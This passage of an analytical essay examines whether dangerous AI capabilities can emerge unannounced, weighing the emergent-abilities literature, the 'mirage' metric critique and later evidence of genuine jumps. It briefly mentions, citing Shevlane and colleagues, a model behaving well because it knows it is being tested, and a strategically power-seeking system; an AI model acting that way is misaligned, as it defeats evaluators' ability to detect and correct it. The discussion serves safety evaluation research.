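Some of these citations also go beyond what Wei and colleagues showed. Shevlane and colleagues cite them to support the statement that new capabilities are "often unforeseen by their developers". But Wei and colleagues recorded the scale at which scores rose, and did not collect developers' predictions and compare them with the results. They argued that the rises were unpredictable because extrapolating from flat scores at smaller scales would predict flat scores at larger ones. Anderljung and colleagues support the Unexpected Capabilities Problem with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. These examples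 show that specific scores can jump, but not whether dangerous capabilities do the same.

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wrote that no broadly capable model yet appeared to have capabilities dangerous enough to meet their definition, so the danger premise had no confirmed case. Their most concrete example of a dangerous AI system is a narrow drug-discovery program that proposed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, including known chemical weapons, after researchers told it to look for toxic molecules. They exclude such systems from their proposals because the harms are intended, or at least foreseen.

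Bowman did offer a case from a general model, GPT-4. He wrote that it appeared at first to have several unwanted skills, "like teaching laypeople to prepare biological weapons", which OpenAI had to work hard to remove. This supports the idea that a developer can produce a harmful skill unintentionally. It doesn't show whether the skill appeared abruptly, because he compared no smaller models, and it somewhat weakens the testing premise, because OpenAI found the problem before release. It also partly conflicts with the later judgement that no such model had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The difference may depend on how much practical help counts as "teaching", which none of these authors measured.

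So in 2023 the danger premise was an inference, and there are two ways to make it. The first is by analogy. If performance on arithmetic and exam questions can jump, there is no obvious reason why hacking ability could not jump too. The analogy is reasonable but limited, because only about a third of the BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues sorted had jumped, and they found no clear pattern in which ones. By itself, it suggests that some dangerous capabilities would arrive abruptly and others gradually, with no way to tell which.

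The other way to support the danger premise is to look at what a dangerous capability consists of. Shevlane and colleagues' entry for cyber-offence includes finding vulnerabilities, writing code to exploit them, making good decisions inside a network and evading detection. Much of this is ordinary programming and planning put to a bad use. A model that became good at programming and planning would probably become good at cyber-offence too, whatever its developer wanted. This seems a better reason to believe the danger premise than the analogy with arithmetic. But it also weakens the case for surprise, because a developer who watches a model improve at programming has some warning that it will improve at exploiting flaws in programs. Anderljung and colleagues noted in a footnote that skill at writing and debugging code also applies to finding vulnerabilities.

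### Three strengths of the claim

"A dangerous capability may arrive unannounced" can mean at least three things, and the authors move between them, sometimes within one paper.

| Claim | Wording close to it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Surprise is possible in principle | Harmful abilities "may be difficult to anticipate" (Ganguli and colleagues) | A method that reliably rules out dangerous capabilities in advance |
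| Surprise is likely with present methods | Laboratories "can make few confident predictions" (Bowman) | A good record of forecasts and tests made with those methods |
| Foresight is impossible | "No one" can predict these systems (the pause letter) | Successful forecasts of specific abilities |

It is very hard to deny that surprises are possible, but the same is true of new drugs and new materials, and the possibility alone doesn't show how much anyone should spend on preparing. A policy also needs a rule about who has to prove what. The pause letter proposed that developers should build powerful systems only once "we are confident that their effects will be positive". Under that rule, a bare possibility of disaster is enough to justify stopping, and it hardly matters whether scores on BIG-Bench jump or climb gradually. People who reject the rule need evidence of how likely a surprise is.

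The claim that foresight is impossible is the easiest to attack, and few of these authors consistently hold it. Ganguli and colleagues come close when they write that specific capabilities "can't be predicted ahead of time". Bowman qualifies his version with "largely". Steinhardt thought the future "uncertain" but "not unknowable", and he had begun to organise forecasts of AI progress. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to test weaker models before a large training run and to try to forecast its results. Anderljung and colleagues recommend small-scale experiments for the same purpose. This advice assumes that smaller models provide some information about larger ones.

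Most proponents of the argument claim that surprise is likely with the methods of 2023, and this is the claim worth testing. It could become false as forecasting and testing improve, but surprise could also become more likely if developers start training models in ways that nobody has studied. Evidence that some foresight is possible doesn't settle the question, because people relying on a forecaster who gets one ability right and nine wrong would still be surprised most of the time.

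People can foresee a dangerous capability without knowing when it will appear. The list of nine dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues published in May 2023 is a forecast of sorts, since they named the kinds of ability to watch for before they thought any model posed extreme risks. They could not give a date or a model size. Bowman's claim is also about timing, because he says it is largely impossible to predict "when models will start to show specific skills". A government that expects AI systems to become good at hacking, but doesn't know whether this will take one year or six, is in a much better position than one that never thought of it. Shevlane and colleagues do allow for dangers nobody has considered, and count "unknown threat models" among the limits of evaluation. But the 2022 evidence doesn't bear on those dangers, because every ability in it belongs to a test that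 somebody had already thought to write.

### Which premises the conclusion needs

The four premises depend on one another less strictly than they appear to. Critics have often treated each premise as depending on the one before, as if disproving the jumps would rule out the danger.

The forecasting premise is about whether abilities are predictable, and an ability can be unpredictable without being abrupt. Shevlane and colleagues mention U-shaped scaling, in which performance gets worse as models grow and then recovers. If successive models scored 60, 50, 45, 50, 60 and 70 on some task, the curve would have no sudden jump, but someone who saw only the first three scores would expect the fourth to be lower still. Differences in training data can also make a forecast wrong. A forecaster who looked only at scale would have been wrong about the 62-billion-parameter PaLM, even if every curve had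 been smooth. An ability can also be abrupt but predictable, just as ice melts abruptly at a known temperature.

Abruptness still matters in practice because it affects how much warning smaller models give, though the warning also depends on how far apart the models are in scale. Suppose an ability goes from chance to mastery over a tenfold increase in training compute. A developer who trained a new model at every doubling would have about three models inside that range and would see the ability coming. On the same curve, a developer who multiplied compute by ten each time might see no sign of the ability in one model and mastery in the next. Bowman describes this situation when he writes that a model can consistently fail at a task that a model five or ten times the scale does well.

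The testing premise doesn't depend on abruptness or failed forecasts. Testers can miss an ability that has grown steadily over several generations of models if nobody tried the right prompt. Shevlane and colleagues treat emergence and unnoticed abilities as separate limitations of evaluation. By emergence they mean abilities that appear only at greater scale, which make it harder to learn from small models. They use "capability overhang" for abilities that a model already has but researchers haven't noticed, with chain-of-thought prompting in GPT-3 as their example. They also consider a model that behaves well because it knows it is being tested. Smooth scaling would not protect against overhang or this kind of behavior.

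The danger and testing premises are therefore enough to support the conclusion, if "unannounced" means that the public gets no warning before release. If a model can have a dangerous capability and tests can fail to find it, a company may release the model without knowing about the capability. The other two premises make this more likely, because testers look hardest where they expect to find something. OpenAI's choice of areas for its experts is an example.

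"Unannounced" can also mean that the developer gets no warning before training. Forecasting then matters much more, because even perfect tests on the finished model can't warn the developer before the model exists. Anderljung and colleagues point out that thieves could steal a model before its release, and Bowman thought a system that sought power strategically could be dangerous during development, without anyone deliberately deploying it. Developers can get earlier warning by testing a model at intervals during training, as Shevlane and colleagues recommend, but an abrupt gain between two tests would still take them by surprise.

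Steinhardt's version of the argument rests on even weaker assumptions. He estimated that new AI abilities had taken between six months and five years to go from nascent to ubiquitous, while institutions often take years or decades to respond to a new technology. At those rates, a capability could grow gradually and visibly and still cause harm before anyone had prepared. He compared this to the coronavirus pandemic, when a full policy response took more than a year after the threat was obvious.

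## The 2023 reply that the jumps come from the metric

In April 2023, a month after the pause letter, the Stanford researchers Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo challenged the premise that abilities appear abruptly. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* argued that the jumps in the 2022 graphs may come from the way researchers score answers. On this account, the error rate on each token falls smoothly as models grow, but a harsh metric makes the improvement look like a flat line followed by a leap.

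Schaeffer and colleagues used "emergent" only for changes that are both sharp and unpredictable, which is narrower than Wei and colleagues' basic definition. They did not dispute that large models can do things that small ones can't. Besides the choice of metric, they blamed tests that had too few questions to detect weak performance in small models and included too few large models to fill in the upper part of the curve.

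### From loss to exact match

The derivation starts from the scaling laws. Schaeffer and colleagues assume that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters N:

loss = (N/c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α is negative, so the loss shrinks as N grows. They chose this form for illustration, and the argument needs only a smooth fall. Since the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, the probability of getting one token right is

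p = e^−loss

Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and the metric is exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, whatever happens on the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability of about

p^L = e^(−L × loss)

Token edit distance treats the same output more gently. It counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the model's answer into the correct one. For a model that writes the right number of tokens, this is simply the number of wrong tokens, which averages

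L × (1 − p)

A model that writes too many or too few tokens does somewhat worse than this.

The table applies these formulas to five imaginary models, each with half the loss of the one before.

| Model | Loss per token | Chance of one correct token | Exact match, 5 tokens | Edit distance, 5 tokens | Exact match, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.37 | 0.7% | 3.2 | 0.005% |
| B | 0.5 | 0.61 | 8% | 2.0 | 0.7% |
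| C | 0.25 | 0.78 | 29% | 1.1 | 8% |
| D | 0.125 | 0.88 | 54% | 0.6 | 29% |
| E | 0.0625 | 0.94 | 73% | 0.3 | 54% |

Between A and B, the edit distance improves by a little over a third, while exact match barely rises from the bottom of the graph. The edit distances show that A gets nearly two tokens in five right and B gets three, but someone who saw only the exact-match scores might conclude that neither model could do the task.

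The ten-token column repeats the five-token column one row lower, because doubling the length of the answer has the same effect on exact match as doubling the loss. In general, a longer answer moves the exact-match curve towards larger models without making it steeper. Slides by a Stanford discussion group, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2026), show this by rewriting the formula as e^(−A·e^(−αx)), where x is the logarithm of model size and α is now positive. Answer length affects only A, which sets the position of the curve. The steepness depends on α, the rate at which the loss falls. Improvement on long answers looks more abrupt in published graphs partly because the flat part of the curve falls within the range of model sizes tested.

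The number of test questions matters too. Model A gets about one five-token answer in 150 right. On a test of 100 questions, it would get none right about half the time and one right about a third of the time. A researcher would reasonably record either result as no ability. On a test of 10,000 questions, it would get about 67 right, enough to distinguish it from a model that can't add. For ten-token answers, A succeeds about once in 22,000 attempts, so it would probably get none right even on the larger test.

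This argument assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues say is untrue. They defend the assumption by saying that the resulting curves look like the published ones, and in their appendix they describe one step as an approximation "that would make most mathematicians cry". The assumption affects how large a jump the metric can produce. Suppose two models both get 61% of tokens right on five-token sums. If the first scatters its errors at random, it gets 8% of the sums wholly right. If the second gets every token wrong in some sums and none wrong in the others, it gets 61% wholly right. Both have an edit distance of about 2. Real models presumably fall somewhere between, and the more their errors cluster in particular sums, the less the all-or-nothing rule understates their token accuracy.

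### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the idea on the best-known examples of these jumps. They had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. The models had 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The researchers expected the jumps to disappear under a metric that gives partial credit, the small models to score above zero on a larger test, and scores to fall with answer length as their formulas describe.

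Under exact match, scores on answers of four or five digits stayed low as models grew, then rose sharply. "Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, and the scores improved steadily with model size. With more test questions, every model, including the smallest, did better than chance even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, and edit distance grew roughly in proportion to length, as the formulas imply.

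That is good evidence that the small models' true scores were above zero, but weaker evidence that progress is smooth. The test included no models between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, a 26-fold gap, so the smooth line over that range only connects two points. Schaeffer and colleagues list sparse sampling of large models as one source of false jumps, but it can just as easily hide a real one.

In *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the debate, Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) object to how the retest presents its results. The graph with the extra test data has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which a rise from 10% to nearly 100% takes up no more room than one from 0.1% to 1%. They think the first rise is still a significant jump. A logarithmic axis is right for showing that small models score above zero, but it can't show that the later rise was gentle.

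They also doubt that edit distance measures arithmetic. Their example is 4237 + 5487 = 9724, where a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Popular accounts of the paper have obscured this point. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024) uses 100 + 278 as an example and says that 376 seems a much more accurate answer than −9.34. But if each digit is a token, edit distance gives 376 and 978 the same credit, since each has one digit wrong. The metric tracks how much of the correct string the model produced, which is useful for studying how an ability builds up but is a poor way to judge whether the model's arithmetic can be relied on.

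The formula explains less of the original GPT-3 result than one might expect. If each model in the table is ten times the size of the one before, accuracy rises gradually, and going from B's 8% to E's 73% takes a thousandfold increase in size. GPT-3 went from 8% to 80% on three-digit addition with an increase of only about 13 times. Under the formula, a score of 8% implies a total loss of 2.5 over the answer and a score of 80% implies 0.22, whatever the answer's length, so the loss on those sums must have fallen by a factor of 11. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, the loss on ordinary text falls by less than a fifth over the same range of sizes.

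Exact match hid GPT-3's early progress at addition, but GPT-3 also seems to have improved far faster at addition than at predicting text. However, the formula describes a model that picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. If testers always take the most probable token, small changes in probability can flip an answer, and the loss needn't fall so far. Schaeffer and colleagues ran their models both ways. The derivation also assumes that the loss on one narrow task falls smoothly, which scaling laws for average text don't guarantee. The ReFORM slides likewise object that the whole discussion requires an underlying scaling law.

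### Counting metrics in BIG-Bench

Schaeffer and colleagues could not query Google's or DeepMind's models because outsiders had no access to them, so they used the published BIG-Bench results. They reasoned that if an ability really appears abruptly, the jump should show up under any reasonable metric. If the metric creates the jump, such jumps should appear mostly under a few harsh metrics.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" scored every combination of task, metric and model family with the breakthroughness formula. At most 5 of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred metrics showed any emergence. More than 92% of the BIG-Bench cases on Jason Wei's hand-made list of emergent abilities appeared under one of two metrics, exact string match or multiple-choice grade. Multiple-choice grade is 1 if the model assigns its highest probability to the correct option and 0 otherwise.

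The 92% figure is hard to interpret without the share of all BIG-Bench tasks that use those two metrics, which the paper doesn't give. If most tasks use them, most jumps will fall under them whatever the cause. Many of the other 37 metrics are specialised measures, such as scores for gender bias, that few tasks would need. The count of 5 out of 39 has the same weakness, since it gives a metric that one task uses the same weight as a metric that a hundred tasks use.

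The number of cases counted as emergent also depends on the threshold. Berti and colleagues report that a case counted only if its breakthroughness exceeded 100, which they consider too strict. Four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would have a breakthroughness of 8.5. Even five models scoring 2, 3, 4, 5 and 80 would not have qualified, with a breakthroughness of 78.

Schaeffer and colleagues also raise a statistical objection. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, which gives some 88,000 combinations (they put it at about a million). With that many curves, and only a few noisy points on each, some will appear to jump by chance, so Wei and colleagues' list would include some accidents. Chance can't easily explain jumps that recur across several model families, such as those on arithmetic.

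LaMDA was the only model family whose outputs BIG-Bench had published, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore it. They took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade, and the jumps disappeared when they used the Brier score instead. On a question with two options, the Brier score is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave the correct option, so lower is better. A model that gives the correct option a probability of 0.49 gets a multiple-choice grade of 0, and a model that gives it 0.51 gets 1, but their Brier scores are 0.26 and 0.24.

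This evidence is very limited. Berti and colleagues count three tasks, and say that performance on one of them, matching Swahili and English proverbs, didn't jump under the original metric either.

A better Brier score also doesn't always mean that a model has learned something about the task. If a model guesses at random between two options but always gives its guess a probability of 0.9, its squared error is 0.01 when it is right and 0.81 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.41. A larger model that gives both options 0.5 has a Brier score of 0.25, but it still gets half the questions wrong. Wei and colleagues' loss curves for LaMDA's multiple-choice tasks had shown a similar effect. So a smoothly improving Brier score could mean that a model is slowly learning the subject, or only that it is becoming less overconfident.

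### Jumps made on purpose

Schaeffer and colleagues then ran the experiment in reverse. They knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities in networks that process images, so they tried to produce some by changing only the metric.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" describes an experiment with small autoencoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild it, trained on a standard collection of photographs. The average error in the rebuilt images fell smoothly as the networks grew. The researchers then defined a metric that counted an image as rebuilt only if its error was below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the score stayed near zero and then rose sharply as the networks grew, much like a published emergent ability from BIG-Bench.

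They did the same with Transformers that classify handwritten characters. Accuracy on single characters rose steadily with model size, but the score seemed to jump when they gave credit only for getting a whole group of characters right. A family of older image networks that read handwritten digits behaved the same way.

These experiments prove that the choice of metric alone can produce a jump in a system whose error rate changes smoothly. They can't show that the jumps in language models arose this way. They are mainly useful as a warning that a reader who sees only the jagged curve can't tell whether the metric caused the jump.

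### Multiple choice and averages

Wei and colleagues had already objected that many emergent tasks are multiple-choice, so there is no long answer in which small errors could compound. Schaeffer and colleagues replied that the multiple-choice grade is a step function. The probability of the correct option can rise smoothly, but the grade jumps from 0 to 1 when that option becomes the most probable.

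That works for one question, but a benchmark score is an average over hundreds of questions, and they don't all go from wrong to right at the same model size. The model might get an easy question right at one billion parameters and a hard one only at a hundred billion. Averaging many steps at different sizes gives a slope, so the step function alone can't produce a jump in the score.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives a formula that shows when the metric can produce a jump. Let Z be a hidden continuous measure of how well a model of a given size handles a question, and let τ be the pass mark. The benchmark score is the probability that Z exceeds τ. How sharply the score changes as models improve depends on how widely Z varies from question to question. In the table below, the average Z rises by equal steps across five models, and Z follows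 a bell curve around each average. The last two columns differ only in the spread of Z.

| Model's average, relative to the pass mark | Score if questions vary widely (standard deviation 2) | Score if questions vary little (standard deviation 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 16% | 0% |
| −1 | 31% | 2% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| +1 | 69% | 98% |
| +2 | 84% | 100% |

A jump under multiple-choice grade therefore requires most of the questions to become answerable at about the same scale. This could happen if a program generated the questions from a template, making them about equally hard, or if they all depend on one skill. Lieberum and colleagues' check on Chinchilla suggests a case of the second kind, because a model that can't match an answer to its letter will fail law and chemistry questions alike, and will improve on both once it can.

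For multiple choice, the disagreement is then about why questions flip from wrong to right at similar scales. If they do so because they share a skill, and models acquire that skill over a narrow range of scale, then the jump reflects a change in the models, which the metric makes more visible. Proponents of emergent abilities could fairly say that this is what they meant. Schaeffer and colleagues' simple model doesn't address this case, because it assigns a single probability of being right to a model of each size, so every question flips together.

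The same three researchers, with several new colleagues, later found limits to what the Brier score can do for multiple-choice tests. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024), they examined five families of models on twelve benchmarks, question by question. On one set of science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer correlated strongly with training compute (above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. When they compared the correct answer with the other options, as any multiple-choice score must, only about 40% of the questions still showed a correlation that strong. Using the Brier score did not restore the relationship, and using accuracy weakened it further.

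Whether a model answers a multiple-choice question correctly depends partly on how it spreads probability over the wrong options. Suppose it gives the correct one of four options a probability of 0.4. If it spreads the other 0.6 evenly, it answers correctly, but if it puts all 0.6 on one wrong option, it answers wrongly. The probabilities of the wrong options shift as models grow, and the researchers found that these shifts don't cancel out when averaged over many questions. So for multiple choice, the probability of the correct answer changes smoothly with scale, but it doesn't determine whether the model will choose that answer.

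### Whether partial credit matters

Jason Wei, lead author of the 2022 paper, responded on his website in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* (2023). He accepted that scores on some tasks jump under exact match but improve smoothly under another metric. He argued that the jumps still matter because exact match is often what people want. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but he thought any rule for giving partial credit would be arbitrary.

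He added that a smooth substitute would be very significant if it let researchers predict the scores that matter, but he hadn't seen substantial evidence that one could. In principle, somebody could measure loss and accuracy on small models, extrapolate the loss to a larger model, and convert it back into accuracy. Nobody had shown how well this would work, so the smooth curves only described results that researchers already had.

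Wei also answered critics who said the jumps come from the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis. He replotted the arithmetic results on a linear axis, and the rise between 7 and 13 billion parameters was still there. Others had said that a jump would become a slope if researchers trained models at enough sizes in between. Wei agreed that this was reasonable in theory, but replied that developers don't train models at such fine intervals, and that extrapolating from the flat part of the curve would still give wrong predictions.

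His point about exact match is right about what users want, but it isn't relevant to where the jumps come from. Schaeffer and colleagues advise researchers who want accurate scaling forecasts to use smooth metrics, and those who prefer exact match to collect enough test questions to measure small scores. They don't call exact match a bad metric. The two positions are compatible, because a calculator can go from useless to reliable for a user while its accuracy on individual digits improves throughout.

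Wei also pointed to tasks on which the metric explanation seems to fail. In one, converting phonetic symbols to ordinary spelling, the loss itself bends sharply. Similar evidence has accumulated since. For example, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports a tipping point that remains when performance is measured with the Brier score.

The same question about partial credit arises with dangerous abilities. In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compared emergence to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The height she can jump grows gradually with training, but her chance of clearing the hurdle rises steeply once she can jump nearly a metre. Barak agreed that many abrupt curves disappear under a different metric, but he thought some emergent abilities were real, because many real tasks,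 especially those involving reasoning, require getting every step right.

Breaking into a computer network is a plausible example. Suppose an attack takes twenty steps and fails if any step fails. A model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time completes the attack about 1% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the attack 12% of the time, at 95% it does so 36% of the time, and at 99% it does so 82% of the time. Completed attacks are what harm the network's owner, so the steep curve for completed attacks matters more to the owner than the curve for individual steps.

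A developer who tested the individual steps would see the model succeed at each one 80% of the time and have reason to worry long before any attack succeeded. This is the 2023 paper's most useful lesson for safety testing. But, as Barak stresses, people may not know how to break a complex task into simpler ones until after they have solved it. Multiplying the success rates of the steps may also underestimate the risk. If the model can notice a failed step and retry it once, its chance of completing each step rises from 80% to 96%, and the whole attack succeeds 44% of the time instead of 1%.

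### "To bed"

On 8 May 2023, days after the paper appeared, Stanford's institute for AI research (HAI) publicised it in an article titled *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023). The headline turned the paper's question into a statement. The article quoted the pause letter's warning about emergent capabilities and reported that, according to Schaeffer, people could perhaps set that concern aside. It also said that nobody need worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence by accident. Schaeffer said that if such a system emerges, "we should be able to see it coming."

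The article also differs from the paper in some details. It says that 25 of 29 metrics showed no emergence, but the paper has 39 metrics, of which at most 5 showed emergence. It describes the growth under the other metrics as "continuous, linear", but the paper's formulas give curves.

The researchers' written claims were more cautious, and became more so over the year. In the April preprint of *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), they wrote that "metric choice is likely wholly responsible for emergent abilities". In the version they presented that December at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, they called it "possibly responsible for some claimed emergent abilities". Both versions include a warning not to conclude from the paper that language models cannot have emergent abilities.

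The conference version moved that warning into a new limitations section and added others. Schaeffer and colleagues could not test PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, three of the model families behind the 2022 claims, because their developers kept them private. They also noted that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences, and that they knew of no research on whether people judge answers as all-or-nothing.

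They also allowed for other explanations. One is that the scaling law itself breaks, so that performance really does change course at some scale. They wrote that this explanation and their own could both be true, each for some abilities. Another is that language consists of many separate skills, which networks learn as they grow. A network couldn't do a task that needs several of those skills until it had learned all of them. They called this a "very interesting hypothesis" that merited more study. If it is right, some jumps come from the structure of the task rather than the metric.

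NeurIPS gave the paper one of its Outstanding Paper awards, which helped make it the standard reply to claims of emergence. Koyejo told Quanta the following year that the transition "is much more predictable than people give it credit for". Other researchers the magazine interviewed were less convinced. Alex Tamkin, a research scientist at Anthropic, praised the paper for separating a task into its components, but said that jumps remain in the literature even with one-step predictions or continuous metrics. In 2026, the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still introduced emergent abilities as appearing suddenly, then called the suddenness "contested".

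Even if every 2022 jump had been an artefact, the danger and testing premises would still hold. To foresee a harmful skill, someone must already be measuring a smooth quantity connected to it, on models small enough to be harmless. Schaeffer and colleagues already knew which tasks had jumped when they found that edit distance or the Brier score removed the jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that the paper doesn't explain how to predict which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. "So in that sense," she said, "these abilities are still unpredictable."

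## Jumps that remain under smooth metrics

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a harsh metric can make steady progress look like a jump. Researchers have since looked for jumps that remain under gentler scoring. Some experiments compare finished models of different sizes, some test saved copies of one model at intervals during its training, and others repeat the same training run many times with different seeds. A seed fixes a run's random starting point, so changing it alone can produce a different model. A jump found in one kind of experiment may not appear in the others.

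### A threshold in the loss

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues at Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu AI tested whether smooth scoring removes the jump on exam questions. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, and tested the copies on twelve benchmarks. They plotted scores against the loss on the training text rather than against model size or compute.

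On eight of the benchmarks, including tests of reading comprehension and common sense, scores improved steadily from the start. The other four were MMLU, C-Eval (a similar collection of Chinese exam questions), and English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems. On these, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. A model with that loss typically gives the correct next token a probability of about one in nine. Models of all three sizes had about the same score at the same loss. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models on at most 500 billion tokens each, and none scored far from chance on these four.

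Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two smooth metrics, the probability of the correct option and the Brier score. Both had a turning point at about the same loss as accuracy did. The Brier score had been improving before that point, but Du and colleagues don't count this, because a model that guesses can improve its score just by becoming less overconfident. Their version adds up the squared errors over all four options, so a model that gives every option 25% gets 0.75. The models did better than 0.75 only after the loss fell to the threshold.

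This also weakens a result from the 2023 paper, in which the jumps of Google's LaMDA models disappeared under the Brier score. Du and colleagues suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the score by the number of options, because the plotted values are too low for an undivided score. Pure guessing would then score 0.25 with two options, 0.1875 with four and 0.16 with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better. If they are right, most of the smooth curve reflects models becoming less overconfident.

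Under the smooth metrics, scores still turned upward at a threshold, but they then climbed gradually as the loss fell. Extrapolating from the flat part would have given the wrong forecast, but a developer who regularly tested copies of the model would have seen the climb begin. This evidence covers only two of the four benchmarks, because Du and colleagues did not rescore the maths problems, where exact-match scoring could explain the flat stretch.

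Nobody has explained why four such different benchmarks start improving at the same loss. One possible explanation is the small skill of matching an answer to its letter, which only the largest Chinchilla model had. But RACE, a reading test with a similar multiple-choice format, improved from the start, so the format can't be the whole explanation. Du and colleagues suggest that the four benchmarks are just harder.

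The figure of 2.2 applies only to their training text and vocabulary, since losses on different text aren't comparable. Berti and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Elhady and colleagues in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities once the test material differed from the training material. They also describe work by Gu and colleagues (2025), who mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text and measured how well models learned the facts in them. Learning changed sharply with model size and with the share of biographies in the mixture, and both changes appeared in the loss on held-out text, which is a smooth metric.

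A flat average can also hide changes that cancel out. Wu and Lo (2025), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, split benchmark questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on easy questions rose, fell and rose again, while scores on hard ones fell and then recovered. Suppose four models of increasing size score 50, 60, 50 and 75 on the easy half of a benchmark and 40, 30, 40 and 60 on the hard half. Their overall scores are 45, 45, 45 and 67.5, which looks like no progress followed by a jump, even though the scores on both halves changed at every step.

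### Runs that differ only in their seed

Published scaling curves usually have one training run at each size, because large runs are expensive. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues at Harvard University instead used small Transformers, with 200 random seeds at each network size. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers.

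At many sizes, some of the finished models could add the longer numbers and others failed almost completely, with few in between. As the networks grew, the share of runs that scored above 20% increased gradually, and so did the average score among those runs. The most common score, however, jumped from low to high at one size. A researcher who trained only one model at each size would probably have seen a similar jump.

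Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four successive sizes, and that a successful run scores 90 and a failed one 0. The average score over many seeds climbs steadily, from 9 to 27, 54 and 81. With only one run at each size, there is about a 71% chance that the graph will start at 0, jump to 90 and remain there, and the size at which it jumps is a matter of luck. In a second task, counting, Zhao and colleagues found one seed whose curve was among the sharpest and another whose curve was close to a straight line, with the same data and training settings.

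They also checked whether exact-match scoring had created the two groups. For each test sum they took the loss on the worst-predicted token, and they averaged these losses over all the sums. This measure is strict, since one badly predicted digit gives the whole sum a high loss, but it changes smoothly with the model's probabilities. The two groups still appeared under this measure.

One change was sudden even across the whole population of runs. No run succeeded below a minimum size, but once the networks had three layers, or two attention heads in each layer, some runs did very well. One-layer networks, however wide, never managed sums longer than those they had trained on, though they were perfect at sums of the trained lengths. So Zhao and colleagues accept part of Wei and colleagues' claim, that a skill can require a minimum capacity. But that capacity may be much smaller than the size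 at which a typical run first succeeds.

The same pattern appeared with MMLU, though the runs learned only a modest amount. Training hundreds of language models from scratch was impractical, so Zhao and colleagues took the finished 500-million-parameter model Qwen2.5-0.5B and replaced some of the weights near its output with random numbers. They then trained it further on a mixture of news articles and exam questions, repeating the process 80 times. When exam questions made up 10% of the mixture, one group of runs scored near 0% and another scored 25% or more. The loss on the exam questions also split into two groups, and a statistical test found that a single cluster would produce a split that clear less than one time in a thousand. The loss on the training text formed a single smooth hump across runs.

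Guessing on a four-option test would score about 25%, so the runs near 0% weren't producing valid answers at all. The better group had learned to produce them, and some of those runs had also recovered a little knowledge. This is evidence that learning the answer format can be all-or-nothing, but we can infer little from it about knowledge of law or chemistry. A version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format in every run with the same mixture.

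More scale doesn't make every run better. In another experiment, small Transformers had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted two rules. One, the English rule, moves the main clause's auxiliary verb, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. Applied to "The dog that can swim has barked", the English rule gives "Has the dog that can swim barked?" and the other gives "Can the dog that swim has barked?" Networks with three layers were right about 70% of the time on sentences that distinguish the rules, so they applied neither consistently. With six layers, most runs scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule.

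### What changes inside a model

If a skill either forms or fails to form, something inside the network should change when it forms. In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for that change in Pythia, a family of open models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. They used models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten random seeds for each size.

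Each task was a single prompt with one correct next token. In one, the prompt gave a number sequence starting with 1 and ending with 9, then repeated it up to 8, so the next token should be 9. All ten models with 160 million parameters learned to do this, as did all ten with 410 million, but some smaller models never did. Larger models also learned it earlier on average, though the timing varied by seed.

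Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability each model gave to the correct token, which is a smooth metric. It stayed very low, then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next. For most of training, the copies are 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so a rise between consecutive copies takes less than 1% of the run.

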